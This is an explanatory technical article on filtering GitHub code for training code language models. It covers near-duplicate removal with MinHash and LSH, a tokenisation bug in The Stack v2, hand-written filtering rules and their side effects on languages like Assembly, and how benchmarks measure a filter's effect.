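# Filtering training data for code language models: precision, coverage and the loss of useful code

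## What raw code contains and what a filter can get wrong

A code language model is a neural network that writes, completes and repairs computer programs. It learns from existing programs, most of them in public repositories (shared project folders) on the website GitHub. Anyone can publish there, so the public code includes operating systems, abandoned experiments and many copies of the same library. Developers of code models therefore filter the raw collection before training. A filter is any procedure that decides which files or examples stay in the training data, from a one-line rule about file length to a second neural network that grades every file.

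Filters keep some worthless files and discard some useful ones. The second mistake gets less attention because developers train on the files that remain and have little reason to review those they removed.

### Two stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. Pretraining is the first and by far the larger stage of training. The network processes a stretch of code or prose and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller set of selected examples, usually requests paired with good answers.

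*Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens: 1 trillion from web pages about code and mathematics, 4 trillion of code, and a final 1 trillion from specially selected and very long files. Fine-tuning then used about 3 million pairs of instructions and responses, followed by about 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The GitHub code contained roughly 1 trillion distinct tokens, so the model must have trained on much of it more than once. How strictly to filter depends partly on the token budget, which is the total number of training tokens including repeats.

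Some developers now add "midtraining", a stage in which a pretrained model trains on whole repositories before the later stages that prepare it to work as a software agent. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is an open recipe for this stage.

The practical choice of filters depends largely on the training stage. Pretraining uses billions of files, so a filter must use very little compute on each one. At a stage with three million examples, a developer can run every program and check the result.

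### What a crawl of GitHub holds

The largest open collection of source code is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), built from a crawl of GitHub that finished in August 2025. It has entries for 43.9 billion files from 224 million repositories, but almost two thirds of them, 28.3 billion, are only names without contents. Of these, 13.5 billion are images and other binaries, files above 5 MB, links and the like. The other 14.8 billion are text files in which the language detector recognised no programming language. Most of these are probably data, but they also include programs in languages the detector does not know, so useful code can be lost before any filtering for quality.

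Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, worked from a crawl of similar size. Of the 7.78 billion files that passed a first screening, 18% were C and 16% were Python. Another fifth were JSON, CSS, Markdown, XML and HTML files, which mostly hold data, page styling and documents.

Duplication is the most common defect in raw code. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites a count by Lopes and colleagues, who found that 70% of the files on GitHub were clones. Repetition increases when a developer collects every past version of each file instead of only the latest.

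Programs also write a lot of code, which is often long and repetitive. Tu and colleagues dropped about 137 million files because the first 1,000 characters contained a phrase such as "do not edit" or "generated by". Other files are data tables saved as code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that, after duplicate removal, the previous version of The Stack held 5.29 million files in the database language SQL, totalling 281 GB. The training set kept 4.52 million of those files but only 36 GB. The roughly 15% of files that were discarded had held 87% of the bytes, which is what one would expect if they were mostly database dumps. Data and code can be hard to tell apart, however. The Seed team reproduces a Python script for an LED display that looks like a block of zeros and commas, but the remaining characters form a picture when those are blanked out.

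Some files are broken. The Seed team ran its files through a parser, a program that checks grammar, and discarded those with syntax errors. A parser doesn't catch logic errors. In the team's example, a neatly commented function should print "Freezing" for temperatures below zero, but its condition requires a temperature that is both below 0 and above 1, so the message never appears. The function looks like homework, and public code contains a great deal of similar work, such as calculators, navigation bars and portfolio pages in repositories with a handful of commits and no followers. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a crawl made in 2025 also includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped to write.

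Raw code also contains good code of very different kinds. Tu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Python files by their main purpose. Tools, scripts and reusable libraries made up 53% of the files. Files that mainly implement an algorithm made up 3.7% of the files and only 1.7% of the tokens. The rest were web services, data analysis, tests, settings and material that the classifier marked as unsuitable for training.

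### From the crawl to the training set

Most pipelines go through similar steps, though the order varies: crawl, licence check, duplicate removal, hand-written rules, learned scores, mixing.

The licence check comes early and is unrelated to quality. For 97% of repositories, Lozhkov and colleagues had no repository-level licence on record, so they searched individual files for licence text. They kept code under permissive licences and code with no detected licence, but excluded copyleft code. Copyleft licences, such as the Linux kernel's, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Improving the later filters cannot bring the excluded code back.

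Duplicate removal then collapses identical files and groups near-duplicates, files that are almost the same. In The Stack v2, a bug made this step discard more files than intended, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Hand-written rules drop files with, for example, less than 25% alphabetic characters or a line longer than 1,000 characters. Some pipelines add a quality score, a trained model's rating of how good a file is as training data. The last step, mixing, sets how much of each language and source the model will be trained on. Mixing can also discard good files. Tu and colleagues cut back JavaScript and PHP because those languages had so many tokens, which removed files that had passed every earlier test.

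| Step | Hugging Face | *Seed-Coder* | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 113.7 TB from 224 million repositories | GitHub crawl, all copies included | 7.78 billion screened files |
| After duplicate removal and rules | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens | about 2% of the raw volume | 3.98 billion files |
| After a learned score | no such step | lowest 10% or so removed, about 1 trillion tokens left | 12% of files in 11 languages, about 400 billion tokens |

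These reductions are hard to compare because they start from different material. The Seed team's 98% cut includes exact copies and near-copies of both repositories and files, along with everything that failed to parse. Hugging Face's 86% cut starts from 113.7 TB of cleaner data, which already leaves out restrictive licences and stores each distinct file once. The volume removed also doesn't show how much useful code was lost. Deleting 10% of the bytes can do more damage than deleting 98%, if the 98% were copies and the 10% included the only good examples of something.

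### Precision, coverage and false removal

Suppose somebody could label every raw file as useful or not. Two ratios would then describe a filter:

- precision = useful files kept ÷ all files kept
- coverage = useful files kept ÷ useful files in the raw data

Other authors often write "recall" for coverage. A useful file that the filter discards is a false removal.

Take 1,000,000 files, of which 100,000 are bad. A filter removes 90% of the bad files and 5% of the good ones.

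| | Raw | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 900,000 | 855,000 | 45,000 |
| Bad | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 865,000 | 135,000 |

Precision is 855,000 ÷ 865,000, or 98.8%, and coverage is 95%. Both are high, but 90% of the raw files were already useful, so the filter raised precision by less than nine points. A third of the files it discarded were useful.

Suppose one rare language accounts for 9,000 of the good files and the filter removes 40% of them. The language loses 3,600 files and its coverage falls to 60%, but overall coverage barely changes. It is 95.0%, and would have been 95.4% if the filter had treated the rare language like all the others. Even if the filter had deleted the language outright, overall coverage would be 94.4% and precision would still round to 98.8%. An average over files mostly reflects the common languages, so anything rare has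 to be counted separately.

Real pipelines do treat languages this unevenly. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an earlier model from BigCode, the open collaboration that also built The Stack v2, gives file counts per language before and after applying filtering rules and removing benchmark material. Python went from 12,962,249 files to 12,866,649, a loss of 0.7%. Racket, a small relative of Lisp, went from 4,201 to 3,688, a loss of 12%. The counts don't show whether the 513 missing Racket files were any good, so they don't prove that the pipeline removed useful code. But it removed a share of Racket files more than sixteen times as large as Python's, a difference that the total across languages would hide.

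Most learned filters discard examples that score below a threshold, and moving the threshold trades precision against coverage. The Seed team favoured coverage when it searched web archives for pages about code. Its first classifier found 99% of such pages in a validation set, but only 45% of the pages it retrieved were about code. This is sensible for an early step, because a later model could remove the irrelevant pages but could not recover discarded ones. Tu and colleagues favoured precision when they selected algorithmic code. They accepted a threshold only if at least 85% of the kept files were relevant and it kept at least 80% of the files devoted to algorithms, then ranked the acceptable thresholds by a measure that favours precision. For Python they chose 0.85, the strictest value they tried.

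Tu and colleagues used a language model and a set of keyword patterns to label files as relevant or not, so their 85% precision measures agreement with those labels. Their 80% coverage applies only to algorithm files, not to useful code in general. Such limits are common because nobody has a list of the useful files on GitHub, so developers measure precision and coverage against a substitute for that list.

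### Measuring the effect on the model

Without that list, researchers can train a model on the filtered data and test it. A good experiment changes only the data. Tu and colleagues took a 1.3-billion-parameter model already pretrained on 1.3 trillion tokens and trained a fresh copy on 10 billion more tokens from each candidate dataset, keeping all other settings the same. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a pipeline and trains again to see what that part does. Each of these runs took about three hours on 32 high-end graphics processors, which is why such experiments mostly use small models.

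The two standard tests are HumanEval, with 164 hand-written Python tasks, and MBPP, with 974 tasks from crowd workers. The model gets the first line of a function and a description, writes the rest, and a test harness runs the result against a few test cases. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, a tester draws n programs for a task, counts the c that pass, and computes

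pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked from the n include none of the passing ones. The tester then averages over tasks. The choice of k matters a great deal: a model with a one-in-five chance on a task has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89%. Filter experiments mostly report pass@1.

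HumanEval is so small that one task is worth 0.6 points, and the score of a model that solves about half the tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A two-point gain from a new filter therefore means little by itself. The tests also miss many wrong programs. EvalPlus runs 80 times as many test cases on HumanEval and 35 times as many on MBPP, and under it the Seed team's pretrained model fell from 77.4% to 68.3% on HumanEval and from 82.0% to 69.0% on MBPP. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. The Seed team found that rival models from the Qwen2.5-Coder series scored much higher once the prompt followed a chat format.

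Fill-in-the-middle tests are closer to the work programmers do in existing files, where they spend much of their time. The model receives the code before and after a gap and supplies what is missing. A higher HumanEval score does not guarantee better results on these tests. DeepSeek-Coder's 6.7-billion-parameter base model solves 47.6% of HumanEval against 77.4% for the Seed team's base model, yet it is slightly better at filling in single missing lines, 84.0% to 82.4%. The Seed team's model leads again on CrossCodeEval, where the missing line depends on other files in the project. These tests are commonly scored by exact match, which marks a correct line as wrong if it differs from the original at all, even in a variable name.

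Harder benchmarks can separate models that score the same on HumanEval. In the Seed team's comparison, two fine-tuned models of similar size, CodeQwen1.5-7B and OpenCoder-8B, both scored 83.5% on HumanEval but scored 3.0% and 17.1%, respectively, on LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use 139 software libraries. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a real reported bug in one of 12 Python projects, with access to the project's whole code. Scores on such a test depend on much besides pretraining data, including the software that lets the model open and edit files, so they are an imprecise way to judge a filter.

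The answers to public benchmarks may be in the training data, so developers filter for them as well. The Seed team deleted anything that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark, which surely removed some uncontaminated files too. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* removes the SWE-bench projects, their forks, and files that contain solutions to HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench. Chopra shows that such filtering can easily miss answers when the training data includes project histories, because a SWE-bench fix survives in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed.

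Developers can evaluate a model without programming tasks by measuring its loss on code held out from training. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in that code, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token, and lower is better. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI moved away from public benchmarks for GPT-4.5 and relied on held-out internal sources such as its own code repository.

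Held-out loss is a precise measure because every token contributes to it, but it depends on which code the developer holds out. A random sample of the raw crawl contains many generated files and copies, so a filter that removes such material may raise the loss on that sample even as the model gets better at writing programs. Loss on a sample of the filtered data is biased the other way, because it favors a model that has learned the kind of code the filter keeps. A private repository avoids both problems, but the loss on it only measures how well the model predicts one company's code.

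"Useful" code has no fixed definition. Tu and colleagues did a separate 10-billion-token training run on each kind of Python file, and the 3.7% of files that implement algorithms produced the best scores on HumanEval and MBPP. This is unsurprising because both tests consist of short, self-contained functions, which algorithm files resemble. The midtraining recipe, which prepares models for work on whole projects, keeps a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same repository. That rule would remove a collection of stand-alone algorithm solutions, even though such files are close to ideal training data for HumanEval and MBPP.

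## Removing near-duplicate files

Copies fill the token budget with text the model has already learned, and heavy repetition can make the whole model worse. Chopra cites an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of a corpus 100 times raised the loss of an 800-million-parameter model to that of a model half its size.

Identical files are easy to remove. A program computes a hash of each file's contents, a short number that is the same for identical files, and keeps one file per hash. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, found only 5.28 billion distinct files among the 51.76 billion in their crawl. But changing a single character changes the hash, so a copy with a new copyright year or one renamed variable is counted as distinct. Finding these near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity and a way to apply it to billions of files without comparing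 every pair.

### From a file to a cluster of copies

A program first splits each file into words, usually at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore. It then takes every run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram or shingle (a unigram when n = 1). It represents the file as the set of these n-grams, ignoring their order and any repeats.

The similarity of two files A and B is their Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

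J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for files with no n-grams in common to 1 for files with the same set of n-grams. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (Mou, 2023) gives an example using short sentences. "Deduplication is so much fun" contains three 3-grams, and the same sentence with "and easy" added at the end contains five. The sentences share three of the five distinct 3-grams, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

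Comparing full sets is slow, so the program reduces each file to a MinHash signature. It applies a hash function to every n-gram in the file and keeps only the smallest result. When two files go through the same function, every n-gram in their union is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two minimums agree exactly when that n-gram occurs in both files. The chance of agreement is therefore J. Repeating this with 256 different functions gives 256 numbers per file, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates J. At a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.03. Mou's example uses five functions, which is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the two signatures agree in four places, giving an estimate of 0.8 for a true value of 0.6.

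Short signatures still leave too many pairs. A billion Python files, roughly what Tu and colleagues had after cleaning, form more than 5 × 10^17 of them. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts two files forward as a candidate pair only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For files with similarity s, one band matches with probability s^r, so the chance that the program proposes the pair is

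1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For example, with 32 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with similarity 0.5 becomes a candidate 12% of the time, a pair at 0.7 does so 85% of the time, and a pair at 0.85 almost always does. The probability rises steeply with similarity, but there is no exact threshold above which every pair becomes a candidate and below which none does. Using more numbers per band makes matching stricter, and using more bands makes it looser.

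Published settings differ a great deal on this point. Tu and colleagues use 17 bands of 15 numbers. They link two files on one shared band in Go, Rust and R, on two in Java, C++ and shell scripts, and on three in Python, JavaScript, PHP, C# and Ruby. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, use 16 bands of 128 numbers. The formula, extended to the case of three shared bands, gives these chances of linking a pair:

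| True similarity | Tu and colleagues, one band | Tu and colleagues, three bands | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | under 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.85 | 79% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 98% | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 2% |
| 0.98 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |

Huang and colleagues' setting catches little except nearly identical files, which fits their report that this step removed only 6% of file volume after exact copies were gone. Papers that report removing near-duplicates can evidently mean very different things by it.

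The next step puts all files that are linked, directly or through other files, into one cluster. Files linked only through others can have a low Jaccard similarity. If A and B have a similarity of 0.7, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.4. Two files joined by a chain of four such links may not share a single n-gram. Large clusters can therefore contain files that are clearly not copies of each other.

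Finally, the program keeps one file from each cluster and discards the rest. The whole process is inexpensive. Mou processed 1.4 TB in just under four hours on rented machines costing $15 an hour.

### The first evidence, from 2022 and 2023

The experiments that made near-duplicate removal standard used models that are very small by present standards. Kocetkov and colleagues split files into single words, set the similarity threshold at 0.85 and recalculated the similarity of candidate pairs to remove false matches. Near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on Python, each for 235.9 billion tokens, with and without the near-duplicates. The scores below are pass@1, in percent.

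| Training data | HumanEval, copies left in | HumanEval, copies removed | MBPP, copies left in | MBPP, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences | 11.0 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| All licences | 13.1 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 |

A gain of three points on HumanEval would prove little alone, but removing near-duplicates raised pass@100 by 7 to 10 points in all four comparisons. It shrank the permissively licensed Python from 190.7 GB to 80.4 GB, so the model with the smaller dataset was trained on each remaining file more than twice as often. Repeating fewer files evenly worked better than training on more files, some of which were repeated many times.

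The team discovered late that 338 of the Python files in its all-licence data contained HumanEval problems. Near-duplicate removal left 291 of these files in place, so it does not replace searching for benchmark answers. Deleting the files with exact copies of the problem text changed the HumanEval pass@1 scores by about one point, up in one dataset and down in the other, so memorised answers are unlikely to have produced the gains.

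Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *SantaCoder* on 200,000 raw Python files by comparing the clusters with the files' true similarities. Unigrams with a threshold of 0.85 produced about 20% false positives, meaning files grouped as copies although their true similarity was below the threshold. Unigrams cause these errors because Python files on different subjects still share many words. A shared sequence of five words is much stronger evidence of copying.

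Longer n-grams also miss more real copies, so the team compensated by lowering the threshold, and settled on 5-grams with a threshold of 0.7. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.85, the share of copies missed fell from 35% to 24%. The new settings removed a further 16–20% of files from data that had already been through the 2022 procedure.

The stricter setting had a small effect on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Scores rose by 1 to 3 points on HumanEval and 1 to 4 points on MBPP across Python, Java and JavaScript. On filling in a missing line, Python went from 42% to 45% and Java from 64% to 66%, but JavaScript fell from 61% to 57%. Each difference amounts to a few tasks. The consistent gains on the two function-writing tests support the stricter setting, but the JavaScript drop suggests it may not help everywhere.

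BigCode then stopped checking candidate pairs. Mou reports that treating every candidate as a true copy gave the best model and saved time, and reasons that the project could tolerate losing a few wrongly matched files. Without the check, the curve from the LSH formula in effect determined which files were matched, and any mistake in the n-grams directly affected the matches.

### The blank words in The Stack v2

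The Stack v2 lost many files because of a bug caused by one missing character. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the Hugging Face team found the bug while building duplicate removal for v3. The code split text at the pattern `\W`, which matches a single character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, instead of `\W+`, which matches a whole run of them.

Take one line from the top of a C++ file:

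`#include <vector>`

The separators are the hash sign, the space, the two angle brackets and the line break. If each one is a separate cut, there is nothing between the previous line break and the hash sign, nothing between the space and the opening bracket, and nothing between the closing bracket and the line break. The program nevertheless records an empty string in each of those places. The line becomes five "words":

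(blank), include, (blank), vector, (blank)

Those five tokens form a complete 5-gram, which also appears in every other C++ file that includes the same header after another line. With `\W+`, the line yields only "include" and "vector", so a 5-gram starting there runs into the third line, for example "include vector include string include". It matches only in files that list the same headers in the same order.

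Indentation is worse because it puts many separators in a row. In a function that begins `main() {` and continues on the next line with four spaces and `return`, there are nine separators between "main" and "return", so the program inserts eight blanks. One of the resulting 5-grams is five blanks, and another is four blanks and "return". Nearly every C++ program contains similar 5-grams. Jaccard similarity works on sets, so the all-blank 5-gram counts only once per file. The many 5-grams with only one or two real words did more harm. They behave much like unigrams, which Ben Allal and colleagues had found to produce too many false positives. The threshold had also been lowered from 0.85 to 0.7, so files needed less overlap to count as near-duplicates.

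Ordinary C++ therefore turned into mostly empty n-grams, so unrelated files looked alike and the pipeline discarded far too many of them. The problem was worst for languages with a lot of punctuation and deep indentation, features that are unrelated to code quality.

The fault may be older than v2. The function Mou published in May 2023 passes everything the split returns into the n-grams, including empty strings. If the SantaCoder experiments ran on the same code, some of the extra 16–20% of files removed were not copies, yet the scores still rose. A small model with a fixed training budget can do without many good files, but a larger model with a longer training run might not.

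In Chopra's recent measurements on version histories, BigCode's released script cut a typical repository's history to 2.0 times the size of its current code, while Chopra's own implementation of the same method cut it to 3.1 times. Chopra doesn't explain the gap. Blank words would make the script remove more, but other differences between the two programs could also be the cause.

### Why version 3 is so much larger

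It would be easy to credit the repair with the whole growth of the dataset. Hugging Face gives these sizes:

| | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-duplicate removal | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Share kept by that step | 48% | 87% |
| Training set | 2.0 TB | 15.9 TB |
| Share kept by the later steps | 6% | 16% |

The training set grew almost eightfold, and most of that growth must come from something other than the repair. Even if the repair accounted for the entire rise from 48% to 87%, applying it to v2's collection with the later steps unchanged would have enlarged the training set only from 2.0 TB to about 3.7 TB.

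The full v3 collection is 1.7 times larger than v2's, mainly because a new crawl covers about two more years of GitHub. The steps after duplicate removal also keep a much larger share of the data in v3. Lozhkov and colleagues report that in v2, Java fell from 548 GB after duplicate removal to 199.7 GB in the training set, and JavaScript fell from 1,115 GB to 200.0 GB. Both final totals are close to 200 GB, which suggests a cap. Hugging Face lists caps in v3 for XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript, but not for Java.

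Even the jump from 48% to 87% reflects several changes. The v2 dataset started from every GitHub repository in the Software Heritage archive, while v3's crawler skipped forks (copies of a repository under another account) unless they had at least five stars. Lightly edited forks contain many near-duplicates, so v3 probably had fewer to remove. But v3 also compares files across all languages, whereas v2 compared them only within a language. This lets v3 remove additional files, such as a TypeScript file that differs little from its JavaScript original.

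Hugging Face reported sizes for v3 but no scores for models trained with and without the repair. Nobody has measured how many good C++ files v2 lost or how much they would have helped a model.

### Checking the pairs and choosing the survivor

Version 3 also brought back the check that BigCode had dropped. After LSH proposes candidate pairs, the pipeline accepts only those whose full 256-number signatures give an estimated similarity of at least 0.7. With 32 bands, for example, LSH proposes about 42% of pairs with a true similarity of 0.6, but only about 1 in 2,000 such pairs have signatures that reach the 0.7 threshold.

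Hugging Face describes the result as free of false positives, which is a little too strong because the check uses an estimate and only tests pairs. If the accepted pairs are then joined into clusters, as Hugging Face describes for the full collection, a chain of correct matches can still put files with little in common in the same cluster. The check would also have missed the fault in v2, because it would have compared signatures built from blank words and accepted the same wrong matches.

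From each cluster, v3 keeps the file from the repository with the most stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to one with a permissive licence, then to the one created first. These rules ignore how recent a file is, so if a famous project bundles an old copy of a small library, and that copy is similar enough to the current version to fall in the same cluster, v3 keeps the old copy and removes the current one.

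Chopra measured the effect of near-duplicate removal on a collection that includes every past version of each file. The typical repository's history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and matching by hash removes almost none of it because each version differs slightly. BigCode's local script removes most of the repetition, but it keeps whichever file in each cluster came first in its input. With the input in effectively random order, the current version survived for only 52% of files in a random sample of 306 repositories, and for 40% in a set of mature ones. Keeping the newest file in each cluster raised both figures to 94%. In the random sample, this increased the volume kept only from 2.0 to 2.1 times the current code.

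Chopra did not train a model on either version, so the harm from stale files is plausible but was not measured. Chopra cites Jahanshahi and Mockus, who found a more recent version in the same repository for 17% of The Stack v2's files. Roughly one in six of these updates fixed a bug. Two files that differ by a one-line fix are almost identical by Jaccard similarity, even if only one of them works. Both versions are useful to a model that is learning to make such fixes, and Chopra advises against merging versions in data that teaches edits.

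Tu and colleagues partly avoid the choice by keeping half of every cluster, ranked by stars, repository age and length. This protects coverage, since a wrongly grouped file has at least an even chance of being kept, but a script with 1,000 copies still appears 500 times. The step removed 45% of the Python files. Since it never removes more than half of a cluster, at least 91% of the Python files must have been in one.

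The pipeline can also lose useful code because of the order of its steps. In v3, it chooses which copy to keep before it applies rules such as those on line length and encoded data. If the most-starred copy contains a line of more than 1,000 characters, the rules delete it, and the pipeline has already discarded a clean copy from a less popular repository.

### Single files or whole repositories

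All the procedures so far compare files. A developer can instead treat each repository as one long document and remove only repositories that resemble each other, as the DeepSeek-Coder team reports doing. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 485.8 million Python files from 11 million repositories and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset.

| Unit of comparison | Kept | Tokens kept |
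|---|---|---|
| File | 30.5 million files | 32.7 billion |
| Repository | 7.5 million repositories | 99.5 billion |

The model trained on the file-level data did clearly better on HumanEval and MBPP throughout training, because repository-level removal had left many duplicate files in place. Of the 99.5 billion tokens it kept, 52 billion were in files that were exact copies of another file. Two repositories can differ as a whole and still contain the same copied libraries. Running file-level removal on the repository-level result removed another 68 billion tokens, which left about as much as file-level removal alone had kept.

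Huang and colleagues also tried cutting the data into chunks of 4,096 tokens and removing similar chunks, which took out only 0.04 billion more tokens after file-level removal. This small reduction is weak evidence that no repetition remained, because they joined the files in random order before cutting, and two copies of a function rarely fall at the same place in their chunks. Chopra searched for copied passages directly and found that, after file-level removal, 4.5% of the source code in the median repository still lay inside passages of at least 128 bytes that also occurred in the repository's other files.

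Repository-level removal thus wastes much of the token budget on copies. File-level removal leaves projects incomplete, which tests of single functions, such as HumanEval and MBPP, cannot detect. If two projects contain the same helper file, only one keeps it. The other still imports the helper and calls its functions, but lacks their definitions. Training on such projects prepares a model poorly for tasks that require reading several files together. The Stack v3 groups its files by repository so that models can learn from whole projects, but it keeps only one file per cluster across the entire collection, so a project loses any file that a more popular repository also contains.

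Hugging Face's full collection retains every near-duplicate and labels each with its cluster number. A developer can use those labels to keep one copy per cluster for general pretraining and restore the removed files for a stage that trains on whole repositories.

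## Hand-written rules and popularity cutoffs

After removing duplicates, most pipelines apply hand-written rules. Each rule computes one number for a file, such as the length of its longest line, and discards the file if the number is above a maximum or below a minimum. These rules need no trained model and very little computing time.

### The standard list

BigCode drew up the list that many open projects start from for *StarCoder*, and Lozhkov and colleagues extended it for The Stack v2. The Stack v3 applies nearly the same rules. According to *Seed-Coder*, the DeepSeek-Coder team also took over BigCode's list, and the Qwen2.5-Coder team used similar rules. These are the thresholds in The Stack v2:

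| Rule | It discards a file if | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Line count | the file has more than 100,000 lines | data, generated code |
| Line length | the average line exceeds 100 characters, or the longest exceeds 1,000 | compressed scripts, data on one line |
| Letters | fewer than 25% of the characters are letters | tables of numbers |
| Generated-file markers | the first five lines contain a phrase such as "auto-generated", or a detector based on GitHub's own flags the file | code that a program wrote |
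| Encoded data | one run of encoded data exceeds 1,024 characters, or such runs fill more than half the file | images, keys and other binary data stored as text |
| Visible text (HTML only) | a reader would see under 100 characters of text, or the text is under 20% of the file | pages that are almost all markup |
| Data formats (JSON, YAML, plain text and two others) | the file has more than 512 lines | data |

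The rules overlap on purpose. Base64, a common way to store binary data as text, consists mostly of letters, so it passes the letter rule. Base64 split into short lines also passes the line-length rule, and only the encoded-data rule, which searches for long unbroken stretches of such characters, will find it.

The line-length rule mainly targets minified JavaScript, code that a tool has squeezed onto one line so that web pages load faster. StarCoder's rules and its removal of benchmark material together removed 7% of the JavaScript files but 54% of the bytes. Minified scripts are few and very large, so they probably account for most of that gap. Markdown, HTML, TeX and six other formats have a limit of 100,000 characters per line instead of 1,000, because people often write a whole paragraph of prose as one line.

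A model only needs to learn the format of JSON and YAML files. StarCoder kept JSON files only if they had 50 to 5,000 characters and more than half of those were letters, which removed about 70% of the files and 98% of their volume. It applied the same rules to YAML, along with limits on line length, and removed about 20% of the files and 90% of their volume.

StarCoder filtered HTML files by how much prose they contained, keeping 3.3 million of 9.5 million files and 20% of the bytes. A page that draws a chart or runs a small game may show only a few words, so the rule can discard the markup and scripts a model would have to learn to write such a page.

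The marker rule can remove hand-written code and keep generated code. It would remove a hand-written tool whose opening comment explains that it deletes auto-generated files, because the comment contains the marker phrase. The phrase search misses a generated file whose marker is on line eleven, below a ten-line licence notice.

Neither version of The Stack lists a syntax check among its filters. The Seed team discards files that do not parse, and Huang and colleagues do the same for Python. Whether a file parses can depend on the language version. A Python 3 parser rejects `print "hello"`, which was correct in Python 2, so checking only against Python 3 also deletes a lot of older working code.

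### The letter rule and Assembly

BigCode wrote the letter rule after noticing that MATLAB files often held large arrays of numbers. A trial on a small subset showed that the rule also caught many good files in some other languages, Assembly among them. Assembly is the human-readable form of a processor's instructions, and programs written in it contain many numbers. This line, for a Motorola 68000 processor, stores four constants:

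`dc.w $0000,$0010,$0020,$0030`

Only 3 of its 28 characters (11%) are letters, far below the threshold. Letters and digits together make up 68%. A program with long tables like this can fail the rule even if the instructions that read them are well written.

BigCode found the problem before building the final dataset. The team inspected files with the 25 extensions that had the most detections and decided for each extension whether to apply the rule. In the end, StarCoder's filters removed only 477 of 248,396 Assembly files. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues changed the rule to count letters and digits together in Motorola 68K Assembly and WebAssembly files. The Stack v3 does the same for Assembly.

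In these languages, the changed rule no longer catches the kind of file BigCode designed it to catch. A table of numbers is mostly digits, so it passes a test that counts digits.

The Stack v2 still applied the letters-only rule to ordinary Assembly, which its language detector treats as a separate language. The volume of ordinary Assembly fell 41%, from 13.0 GB after duplicate removal to 7.7 GB in the training set, compared with a loss of about 1% in StarCoder. The letters-only rule may have contributed, as may the encoded-data rule, which looks for long runs of hexadecimal bytes, a normal way to write constants in Assembly. The totals do not show which rule removed what, or how much of the removed code was useful.

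### Checking file extensions by hand

BigCode also had people inspect the data. For each language, the team drew 30,000 files at random, sorted them by extension and kept at most 1,000 per extension. Eighteen volunteers then reviewed 300 extensions, reading 50 to 100 files for each, or 15,000 to 30,000 in all. They judged whether the files looked like normal code written by people and recorded whether the letter and line-length rules suited each extension.

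As a result, BigCode dropped 36 extensions and switched off the line-length rule for 27 others. The volunteers also found that some extensions contained a lot of XML, a general format for structured data. More than half of the `.sld` files were XML, for example. BigCode added a rule to remove any file with an XML declaration in its first 100 characters, and reported few false positives.

XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents, is itself written in XML, so BigCode exempted it. Filtering still reduced XSLT from 43,095 files to 6,513, a loss of 85%. The paper doesn't explain why. The exemption may have failed, or another rule may have removed the files.

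Reading 50 files is enough to tell whether an extension is mostly junk, but it can miss a small share of good code. If 5% of the files are real programs, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 8% of the time, and dropping the extension will then remove them all.

Hand-compiled lists can also contain mistakes. StarCoder's training data has no Swift, the main language for iPhone apps, because someone accidentally left it off the list. The training set of The Stack v2 has 7.2 million Swift files. Checking the rules would not have caught the error, because no rule removed Swift.

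For The Stack v2, 15 volunteers inspected about 1,000 further file extensions, each with more than 1,000 files and more than 0.5% of its language's files, and rejected 130. Lozhkov and colleagues kept the smaller extensions without inspection, which protects coverage of rare material and adds few uninspected files.

### More than a hundred rules

Huang and colleagues took the approach much further in OpenCoder, with about 130 rules against the 15 or so behind The Stack. Some apply to any text and some to any code. Others are specific to one of eight languages, such as rules on the frequency of `pass` statements in Python or `goto` in C. The team wanted to remove files that depend heavily on other files, contain little logic or depart far from normal formatting. Some of the published examples are:

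| Share of the file | Threshold | Reason the team gives |
|---|---|---|
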